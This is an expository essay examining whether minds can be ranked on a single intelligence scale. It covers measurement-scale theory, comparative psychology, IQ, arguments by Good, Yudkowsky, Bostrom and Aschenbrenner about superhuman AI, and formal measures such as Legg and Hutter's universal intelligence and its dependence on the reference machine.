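# Intelligence as a Single Scale: The View and Its Critics

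## What it means to rank minds on one scale

On the single-scale view of intelligence, minds of all kinds, whether animal, human or artificial, fall at least roughly on one line from less to more intelligent. The view is common in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), where many authors picture progress as movement along the line, up to the human level and then past it. Critics answer that intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately, so for many pairs of minds there is no correct answer about which is more intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call the view the "linear model" and argue that any attempt to put all minds on one line rests on arbitrary choices.

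"Dogs are smarter than cats" is an everyday example of the kind of claim in dispute. It could mean that dogs do better on every mental task, or only on the tasks the speaker has in mind, such as following commands. *In what sense are dogs special?* (2018), by the psychologists Lea and Osthaus, reviews experiments on dogs alongside work on cats, wolves, spotted hyenas, chimpanzees, dolphins, horses and pigeons. They considered the senses, the understanding of objects, spatial ability, social ability and self-awareness separately, and concluded that dog cognition does not look exceptional. They explicitly declined to rank dogs against other species by intelligence.

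### Order and distance

Ranking minds on one scale means claiming that they form a total order, in which, for any two minds, either one is ahead of the other or they are level. The ranking must also be consistent, so if a gorilla is ahead of a cat and the cat is ahead of a squirrel, the gorilla must be ahead of the squirrel.

Critics mostly attack the requirement that every pair of minds be comparable. They claim that some pairs have no order, which is different from being equal. If a crow and an octopus were equally intelligent, a crow with a slightly better memory would be more intelligent than the octopus. Someone who still thinks neither is more intelligent after that improvement therefore thinks the two minds can't be ranked.

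Even a complete ranking does not show how far apart the items are. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can change without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records only order, so one can replace its numbers with any others that keep that order. On an interval scale, equal differences are also meaningful, as with temperature, Stevens's example. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since 68 is not twice 50. Saying that one thing is twice another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length does.

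Claims about the speed of AI progress depend on what kind of scale intelligence has. If a system scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in five successive years, its growth looks exponential. But if the scores are only ordinal, they could be relabeled 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 without changing the order, and the growth would look linear. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it has a linear ordering. A claim that progress is accelerating also requires the differences between scores to be meaningful, and a claim that intelligence doubles every year requires a meaningful zero point as well.

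Stevens thought that psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and he conceded that treating the scores as if their units were equal often gives useful results. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object to using his categories as a guide in statistical software. Their objection concerns the choice of statistical methods, so anyone who draws a growth curve for intelligence still needs a reason to treat the units on the vertical axis as equal.

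### Dominance and weighting

One can judge which mind is ahead from many separate scores in two ways, by dominance or by weighting. A system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. Weighting means choosing how much each task counts when combining the scores into one. Suppose a person and two machines, A and C, take tests in three task areas.

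| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Combined score, equal weights | Combined score, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Machine A | 95 | 60 | 40 | 65 | 77 |
| Machine C | 96 | 75 | 72 | 81 | 87 |

With equal weights, the person leads machine A by 70 to 65. If area 1 counts for 0.6 of the total and the other areas for 0.2 each, the machine leads by 77 to 70. Only the weights have changed. If areas 2 and 3 share the remaining weight equally, the machine leads whenever the weight on area 1 exceeds four ninths, or about 0.44. Two people who agree on every test result can therefore disagree about whether the person or the machine is more intelligent, and further testing in these three areas will not settle the disagreement.

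Machine C ranks above the person for every set of positive weights. Its lead is 26 times the weight on area 1, plus 5 times the weight on area 2, plus 2 times the weight on area 3, and that sum is always above zero. C also comes out ahead if each mind is scored by its weakest area instead of an average, since the person then scores 70, machine A scores 40 and machine C scores 72.

If intelligence has many dimensions, some comparisons between minds depend on how those dimensions are weighted, and others do not. Critics therefore can't show that "smarter than" is meaningless just by showing that there are many dimensions, because C is ahead of the person on any sensible reading. Nor do clear cases like C establish the defenders' claim that all minds fall on one line, since the order of the person and machine A still depends on the weights. How often the weights matter in practice depends on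 how closely abilities rise together. Psychologists study this using the general factor, or g, a statistical quantity that captures what scores on many different tests have in common.

Dominance also holds only for the tasks on the list. If we add a fourth area in which the person scores 70 and machine C scores 30, C no longer dominates, and with equal weights it now trails by 68.25 to 70. Chilson and Schwitzgebel stress that other creatures can do things humans cannot, such as detect electrical fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering in place. On a list that included every feat of every creature, hardly any mind would dominate any other.

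Stevens's distinction raises a further difficulty for combined scores. Suppose the examiners rescore area 1 so that the person's 70 becomes 50 while the two machines keep their 95 and 96. The ranks in that area don't change, but the person's equal-weight average falls to about 63, and machine A now has the highest average, at 65. A weighted average makes sense only if a point in one area is worth a known number of points in another. Dominance doesn't require this, because it depends only on the order within each area.

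Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a model that scores general intelligence using a full catalogue of task types, a weight for each, and perhaps a penalty for severe incompetence at an important one. A system might score 3.56 on one such model, Model X, but they argue that there would always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Their argument is strongest where nobody has stated a purpose. A hospital choosing software to read scans has good reasons to weight some tasks above others, so its ranking is not arbitrary, but it ranks candidates for that job rather than minds in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for something similar when they describe general intelligence as always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

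### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Three terms name the usual stages on the scale. Narrow AI performs well only on a limited range of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, a computer that played chess better than people and could do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability, though definitions differ. Google DeepMind, in a 2025 statement that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, defined it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel holds that the idea has no essential tie to human beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

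These definitions depend on weights to different degrees. Ranking Deep Blue below a human being gives breadth more weight than strength at chess, and few people would dispute that choice. To apply DeepMind's word "most", someone has to count tasks, and so decide what counts as a single task. Machine A beats the person in one area of three. If an examiner divides area 1 into four tasks and counts the other two areas as one task each, a machine that leads in all four beats the person in four tasks of six, which is most of them. Bostrom's definition comes close to dominance, so a system that met it would lead under nearly any weighting, except one that put great weight on its few remaining weaknesses.

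If intelligence lies on one line, a system that improves gradually from below the human level to above it must at some moment be level with humans, though it need not resemble them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where every hiker passes the three-quarter mark but not by the same path. They themselves hold that the mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

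### The ladder of nature

The idea of a single ranking is far older than computers. Aristotle arranged living things by degree of perfection, and medieval thinkers extended his arrangement into the *scala naturae*, the ladder of nature or great chain of being, which ran from minerals through plants and animals to humans, angels and God. The ranks in this scheme were fixed, but in the early nineteenth century the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that organisms climbed the ladder as they evolved.

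Darwin's theory replaced the ladder with a branching tree, but the older picture survived in the study of minds. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, note that Darwin himself discussed animal minds in terms of their similarity to the human mind, and wrote that the difference between man and the higher animals "is one of degree and not of kind". Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour and learning across species, later spoke of a "phylogenetic scale" from lower to higher animals. In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman gave fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys the same kinds of learning problem. In one, the rewarded choice switched repeatedly, and he looked for species that got faster at adjusting. He classed performances as "ratlike" or "fishlike" and described what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

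William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this language in 1969. According to Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, they argued that living species sit at the tips of the branches of an evolutionary tree, and none is higher or lower than another. Rats did not descend from goldfish, so comparing the two cannot trace the steps by which intelligence evolved. Dewey (2007), in an online psychology textbook, objects that the order rat, cat, monkey, human suggests a somewhat smarter rat would think like a cat. Writers on AI, including Kevin Kelly in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, have since borrowed the comparison.

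The objection is sound, and Macphail accepted it, but it concerns only descent. Cousins do not descend from one another, yet one can still rank them by height. The evolutionary tree removes one reason to expect a single order of ability among species, but it does not show that no such order exists. Macphail regarded this as a question for experiment, and thought it would be reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems. If that range includes everything the other species can solve, his criterion is close to dominance. If each species can solve some problems that the other cannot, which range is wider depends on how one counts problems, and so the ranking again depends on weights.

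Macphail concluded that the experiments had not demonstrated any differences in intellect among non-human vertebrates. He proposed that psychologists assume there are none, and that humans differ from other vertebrates in having a special capacity for acquiring language. The scale would then have only two positions, one for humans and one for all other vertebrates. According to Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, his peers' published responses were generally negative. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a later review of research on birds, reports clear differences among bird species and between birds and other animals.

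Researchers still disagree about the views that succeeded the ladder. The comparative psychologist Greenberg replied to Hodos and Campbell by defending a modified ladder made of levels of complexity. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, criticise the dominant approach in their field, which they say treats general intelligence as varying continuously across the tree of life. Leadbeater and Thornton see the field moving away from such hierarchies. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, another review of Macphail's claim, recommends comparing specific, measurable capacities instead, because no agreed definition of animal intelligence yields a quantitative scale.

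### The IQ score

The single number for human intelligence came from a practical need. Minton (1998), in an introduction to Binet's work, recounts that the Victorian scientist Francis Galton made the first attempt to measure intelligence and assumed that sharp senses indicated high intelligence. The French psychologists Binet and Théodore Simon took a different approach in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905). They wanted to identify children whose intelligence lagged behind their age, so that schools could place them properly. They arranged thirty short tests in order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In the fourth, the child had to tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood, and in the last, the child had to explain the difference between esteem and affection.

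Binet and Simon thought their scale gave a classification, "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", which was equivalent to a measure for practical purposes. They did not consider it measurement in the strict sense because intellectual qualities "are not superposable", meaning that one cannot lay them against each other as one lays a ruler along a line. They openly gave the most weight to judgment, and ranked one girl very low even though her memory was far better than their own.

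Later psychologists turned the ranking into an intelligence quotient, or IQ, by dividing the age level at which a child performed by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests start from a person's rank among people of the same age and convert it to a scale with an average of 100. The even spacing of IQ points comes largely from that conversion. An IQ score therefore compares people with others of their age on the same set of tests, and an octopus or a chess program has no place on the scale. Extending the scale to them would require arguing that the same tasks, with the same weights, suit every kind of mind.

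## The case for a single scale

The IQ scale covers only people, so writers who put animals and machines on the same line as people have to defend that line in some other way. Their case combines three claims. The ranking claim is that minds of all kinds can be roughly ordered from less to more intelligent. The short-range claim is that the whole human range takes up only a short stretch of the line. The no-plateau claim is that machines move up the line as they improve, and that there is no reason for their progress to stop at the human level.

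A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. A forecaster who expects machines to pass people eventually, but only after taking fifty years to climb from the level of a weak student to that of a great scientist, accepts the no-plateau claim and rejects the short-range claim. The short-range claim needs the most support because it is about distances between levels of intelligence, and a ranking gives only their order.

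### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951) that a machine would probably go from being people's intellectual inferior to their superior once it could do its own programming. He developed this idea into a full argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell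 them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition does not need a single scale. A machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity ranks above every human however the activities are weighted, so Good did not have to say how to compare minds with different strengths, such as a crow's and an octopus's. The design step requires even less, because a machine with no grasp of law or poetry could start the process if it designed machines better than any engineer.

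For the process to continue, each machine must be better at designing machines than the one before it, which ranks the machines by a single skill. That ranking alone does not show that people would be left far behind in intelligence generally. Good also needs the premise that excellent designers can build machines that excel at everything else. The premise is plausible, since a designer can aim at any goal. But before the 1965 paper appeared, an editor's note to Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, because they get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

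Steady improvement doesn't amount to an explosion either. Suppose the first redesign adds 8 points of design skill, the next adds 4, then 2, and so on, halving each time. Every machine is better at design than the one before, but the total gain never exceeds 16 points. Good's definition doesn't rule out shrinking gains like these, though he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur.

Good also held an early form of the short-range claim. In the 1962 essay he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, he wrote, people could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. In 1965 he responded to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless because it is easier to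 make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. Both times he measured the distance between an ordinary mind and a brilliant one in money, without showing how he arrived at the price. He also guessed in 1962 that all this would happen in 1978, which was far too early.

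Good thought that minds could differ in more than their amount of intelligence. He wrote in 1965 that machines were better at routine calculation, in both speed and accuracy, while people had more imagination. He also noted that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and said that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. These remarks don't undermine his argument, because it starts from a machine with no weaknesses relative to people.

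### The line from mouse to Einstein

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used two diagrams to illustrate the claim that human intelligence covers only a short range of the scale in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The first is a line with "Village Idiot" at one end and "Einstein" at the other. He wrote that intelligence looks like this in everyday life because people deal socially only with other people. In the second diagram, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end of a line that continues to the right.

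He defended the second diagram by comparing the design of brains. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he described any genetic differences between them as minor "engine tweaks". He argued that both men differ far more in design from a chimpanzee, and added that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart.

The list of shared parts does not establish this, since chimpanzees have all three as well. A larger difficulty is that two brains can be similar in design but far apart in ability. Bostrom, who reprints a version of the diagram in *Superintelligence* (2014), writes elsewhere in the book that "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" produced a great leap in cognitive ability after humans and the great apes diverged. If so, minor differences between two people's brains might also matter a great deal.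 The chimpanzee's failure to tell the men apart is weak evidence because a chimpanzee is a poor judge of human ability, just as a spectator who doesn't know the rules of chess is a poor judge of how far a club player is behind the world champion.

Similarity of design is better evidence about how hard it is to build a mind. Someone who had built a machine modelled on the human brain and equal to the village idiot might need only small adjustments to reach Einstein. Bostrom concludes in his caption to the diagram that it will almost certainly be harder, and take longer, to build a machine with the general smartness of the village idiot than to improve that machine until it is much smarter than any human. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky expected AI to slowly pass mice and chimpanzees while people kept calling it dumb, and then to cross the human range in about a month. Records of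 how long AI took to cross that range on particular tasks are a direct test of this prediction. The argument from brains is at best indirect, because AI developers mostly do not copy brains, and two minds that are similar as brains may be very different as programs.

When Yudkowsky showed the diagram to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter at the Singularity Summit in 2006, Hofstadter said, "That seems wrong to me." He thought Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky says he was speechless, but he later replied in writing that the right of the scale belongs to far greater minds, such as a computer the size of Jupiter, or the machine in Douglas Adams's novel that deduced the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone could switch it off. He admitted that arguing from such examples is a fallacy, since fiction is not evidence.

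Even with real examples, the reply would not answer Hofstadter's point. A prediction that AI will cross the human range quickly, after a long climb to reach it, relies on that range being short compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and the village idiot. Jupiter-sized minds would only make it short compared with the space above it. Hofstadter could grant that a planet-sized mind is possible and still put Einstein ten times as far from the village idiot as the chimpanzee is.

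The two men could have agreed on every fact about the three brains and still drawn different lines, because neither had said what the line measures. If it measures contributions to physics, Einstein is far to the right and the village idiot is at zero with the chimpanzee. If it measures how many everyday tasks a mind can manage, such as shopping, cooking or giving directions, Einstein and the village idiot are close together and the chimpanzee is far behind. Yudkowsky answered in terms of brain design, a third thing the line could measure. He and Nate Soares have since written that intelligence is not a simple scalar.

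### Bostrom's thresholds

Bostrom turns the line into a vertical axis and plots the capability of the most advanced machine against time. The human baseline on this axis is the effective intellectual capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. He fixes it at its 2014 level so that it doesn't move if people improve. The takeoff begins when a machine reaches this baseline. The civilization baseline is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and strong superintelligence, which completes the takeoff, lies far above that. Along the way, the machine may pass the crossover, after which its own work accounts for most of its further improvement.

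He sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. To estimate which is likely he proposes a schematic equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort applied to the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After the crossover, the effort grows in proportion to the system's own capability. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is then exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with capability, the two increases cancel out and growth is steady. If it rises faster than capability, growth slows down. The imagined redesigns that add 8, 4, 2 and then 1 points fit this last case if each takes equally long. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level, such as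 how easy it is to buy more computers for a program that already works. He thinks a takeoff, if one happens, will probably be explosive.

He also says the equation is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance. Without a unit, the difference between exponential and steady growth has no definite meaning. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* therefore treats the rising curve in his diagram as probably an example rather than a prediction.

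The baselines require less of the scale than the curve does, because to say that a machine has reached the level of a representative adult, one only has to compare the two, not measure distances along the scale. In 2014 that comparison was easy because the best AI was, as Bostrom wrote, far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". Near the baseline, a machine with uneven abilities may be above it on one reasonable metric and below it on another.

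One of Bostrom's examples is a program that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old child but at the speed of software that processes hundreds of millions of web pages. It thinks much faster than an adult, remembers much more and knows much less, and he supposes that the net effect might be roughly human-level problem solving. That net effect is a weighted sum of the program's abilities. Within a few weeks the program has read the whole Library of Congress, which removes its main weakness, its lack of knowledge. On this account, machines pass quickly through the human level because some of their abilities are already far above it when they arrive. In this example, counting several dimensions of intelligence strengthens the case that machines will not plateau at the human level.

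Bostrom acknowledged that machines and animals already exceed people in narrow domains. Bats interpret sonar signals better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic, and chess programs are better at chess. He expected software to surpass people at more and more tasks. But he thought the questions his book is about arise only with machines general enough to substitute for humans across the board, however many narrow tasks software does better. If narrow AI broadens one task at a time, most additions change little, and the ones that matter are those that remove the last jobs for which people are still needed.

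He does not rank all superintelligent minds either. He distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does everything a human mind does but much faster, from collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds working together, and quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He writes that there may be "no definite ordering" of what the three can do directly. He also cites people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognize simple tunes yet perform normally in most other ways, as evidence that general intelligence alone does not account for every mental talent. Though he is the author most often associated with the single-scale view, he holds a weaker version of it, in which a large enough lead is unmistakable but many minds cannot be ranked against each other.

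### School ages for language models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied the single scale to actual systems. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compared OpenAI's successive GPT language models to schoolchildren, describing GPT-2 (2019) as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) as an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 (2023) as a smart high schooler. Under a chart of this progress, he asked the reader, "Where are you on this line?"

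The comparison rests on what impressed people about each model when it came out. GPT-2 could produce a few plausible sentences, including a story about unicorns in the Andes, though it could barely count to five. GPT-3 could correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic. GPT-4 could write and debug fairly sophisticated code, and it outscored most high-school students on the SAT, the American college admission test. Aschenbrenner called comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and the school analogy "highly imperfect". He also said that GPT-4 was much better than smart high schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others. He attributed most of its failures to "hobbling", meaning that the intelligence was mostly there and that better tools and training would let the model apply it. That explanation assumes a single underlying quantity that obstacles hide to different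 degrees on different tasks.

His main chart instead plots effective compute, which combines the physical computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of algorithms. It covers only base models, which haven't yet had the further work that turns them into assistants or agents. Effective compute has a true zero and equal units, so it makes sense to say that one model had a hundred times as much as another. Aschenbrenner added the school ages as labels for amounts of effective compute.

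Aschenbrenner inferred from the chart that a further increase in compute of about 100,000 times over the four years after GPT-4 would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He considered it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. The inference assumes that equal multiplications of compute will keep producing equal gains in ability, and school ages cannot show whether they will. Age is a fair guide to a child's abilities between four and seventeen, but another thirteen years do not add a similar amount. Aschenbrenner used school ages only up to the point where the forecast begins, then switched to occupations and wrote of models as smart as "PhDs or experts". The chart does not show how far an expert is from a high schooler, or whether the two differ in the same way as a preschooler and a high schooler.

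### What supports each claim

The most familiar evidence for a ranking is people's lead over other animals. Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains rather than to its muscles or teeth. His later book, *Superintelligence*, notes that other animals lack complex structured language, have little or no ability to make tools, and have very limited capacities for long-term planning and abstract reasoning. Bostrom also considers whether people are ahead only because they have more computing power or because they pool their efforts. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than humans. Many distinctly human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, while chimpanzees and dolphins develop them far less even with intensive human training.

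This is good evidence for the ranking claim as it applies to people and chimpanzees. The ranking depends on the choice of tasks, but Bostrom specifies complex cognitive tasks that matter to humans, and he notes that a zebrafish's intelligence is excellently suited to its own needs. He doesn't say whether an elephant ranks above a dolphin, and his evidence wouldn't settle it. He establishes something close to Macphail's scale of two positions, with people at one and all other vertebrates at the other. The same evidence doesn't support the short-range claim, since it shows how much ability a modest change in a brain can add.

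The main argument for the no-plateau claim is that brains have physical limits. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 120 metres a second, which limits the size of a brain whose parts must work closely together. For a signal to cross the brain and return within a hundredth of a second, the brain can be at most 60 centimetres across, which gives Bostrom's maximum volume of 0.11 cubic metres. Electronic signals are millions of times faster, so a machine can be far larger. Bostrom adds that people can copy software, edit it and transfer memories between copies, none of which they can do with a brain. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay, describes the human level as an accidental marker, set by things like slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through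 a birth canal. Good had suggested in 1962 that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy.

None of these facts requires a single scale for all minds. A copy of a human mind that ran ten thousand times faster would dominate the original, because it would do every mental task equally well and finish sooner. Bostrom estimates that it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The limits of brains are therefore strong evidence that physics allows minds above the human level. They are weaker evidence about where progress will go, because engineers' methods may also impose limits. Good took that possibility seriously, and described machines that would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but whose work would mostly look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such limit exists.

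The newest reason comes from machine learning. Engineers once wrote a separate program for each task, but deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, has improved many skills together. Aschenbrenner listed gains by models from several developers in coding, essay writing, science questions and school examinations. On MATH, a set of high-school mathematics competition problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent by mid-2022, and later passed 90 per cent. MATH's creators had expected that larger models alone would not be enough. Such gains come chiefly from more computing power and better algorithms. The point at which these inputs make a system equal to a person is not special, which lends the no-plateau claim some support.

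The strongest evidence for the ranking claim comes from comparing a model with its predecessors. GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 at almost everything, so it comes out ahead under almost any way of weighting the tasks. But several abilities can have a common cause without being one quantity. A child's height and vocabulary both increase between the ages of four and ten, but a tall ten-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one. Similarly, a model can improve at every task from one version to the next and still be far ahead of a high-school student at some tasks and far behind at others.

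## Attempts to measure intelligence with one number

If researchers had a number for intelligence that applied to every kind of mind, they could rank any two minds, including a language model and a high-school student with different strengths. IQ can't do this because it only compares a person with other people. According to a Cambridge Blog post about the book *The Measure of All Minds*, intelligence has no gold standard, but nobody can say much about the perils of superintelligence without an effective way to measure intelligence.

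Any such number depends on weights, and much of the argument over the proposals is about whether there is a principled way to choose them.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses definitions by psychologists and other experts into the idea that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It then turns this idea into a formula.

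For Legg and Hutter, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping both coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If they are heavily biased, a capable agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Chess or a mathematics exam fits the same framework, with rewards for winning or for correct answers. The formula is:

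Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward is at most 1, and μ is one of these environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen reference machine, an idealised computer able to run any program. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts twice as much as one with an 11-bit description.

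Simple environments count most because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests do the same. When a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10. A more complicated rule, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Examiners mark 58 as wrong only because they prefer the simpler rule.

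The formula orders some simple agents as one would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, since it earns high rewards in only one fairly complex environment. A basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment by the same formula and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank, but they thought that human universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

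They describe the measure as a way to compare agents directly "on a single scale". Nobody can compute it exactly, since no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning it into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. But a quantity can be well defined even if people can only estimate it, so the more serious question is whether the formula gives one ranking of agents or many.

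### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments and two agents, X and Y. The shortest descriptions of the environments are 3 and 5 bits long on one reference machine, and 5 and 3 bits long on another.

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in environment 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Reward in environment 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
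| Score, first machine | 0.0563 | 0.0656 | | |
| Score, second machine | 0.131 | 0.028 | | |

On the first machine, X scores 0.2 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/32, or 0.0563, and Y leads with 0.0656. On the second machine, where the description lengths are swapped, X leads by 0.131 to 0.028, though both agents behave exactly as before. A smaller change would also put X ahead. X leads whenever environment 2 has more than a third of the weight of environment 1, so shortening the second description from 5 bits to 4 on the first machine would be enough.

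The invariance theorem limits how much a change of reference machine can alter the weights. Any reference machine can simulate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines lengthens a description by at most the length of that program. If the translation programs are at most 2 bits long, no weight changes by more than a factor of four. The order of the agents can still change, as X and Y show.

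Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines compared are simple, and suggested limiting the reference machine's complexity.

Eight years later, Hutter returned to the question with Jan Leike. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), they proved that without such a restriction, the choice of reference machine can give almost any agent a very high or very low score. For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI, the best possible agent on its own machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

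In one proof, Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then choose a machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight. With that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

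They also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents behave differently at some point, there is an environment that rewards only the first from then on, and another that rewards only the second. Even the ranking of a simple learner above an agent that acts at random therefore depends on the weights.

Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose the machines in these proofs, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. But "natural" is hard to define. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define it by how short a program each machine needs to imitate the others, but the probability distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist. One could instead allow only machines that need short programs to translate to and from some standard machine. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General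 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also notes.

The reply rules out a ranking with the do-nothing agent at the top. It does not help with X and Y, because their order depends on one bit and neither machine needs to be contrived. Some critics also reject the principle behind the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as grounds for the formula.

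### No free lunch

A measure that gives every problem the same weight, which may seem neutral, gives all agents the same score. The no-free-lunch theorem states that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when their results are averaged uniformly over every possible problem.

Suppose an agent has seen the sequence 1, 1, 1 and must predict whether the next digit is 1 or 0. If both continuations have equal weight, an agent that expects the pattern to continue and predicts 1 scores 0.5, the same as an agent that predicts 0. If the continuation 1 has a weight of 0.8, the agent that predicts 1 scores 0.8 and the other scores 0.2. If the weights are reversed, the agent that predicts 0 gets the higher score.

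Some critics have argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it does not weight all environments equally. (It could not, since equal positive weights over infinitely many environments would add up to infinity.) Agents differ in overall performance only if some problems count more than others, so anyone who ranks them on a single scale has to assume something about which problems are likely or important.

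### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can increase it by writing knowledge of the task into a program or by training the program on unlimited data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new problems are from those it has already met.

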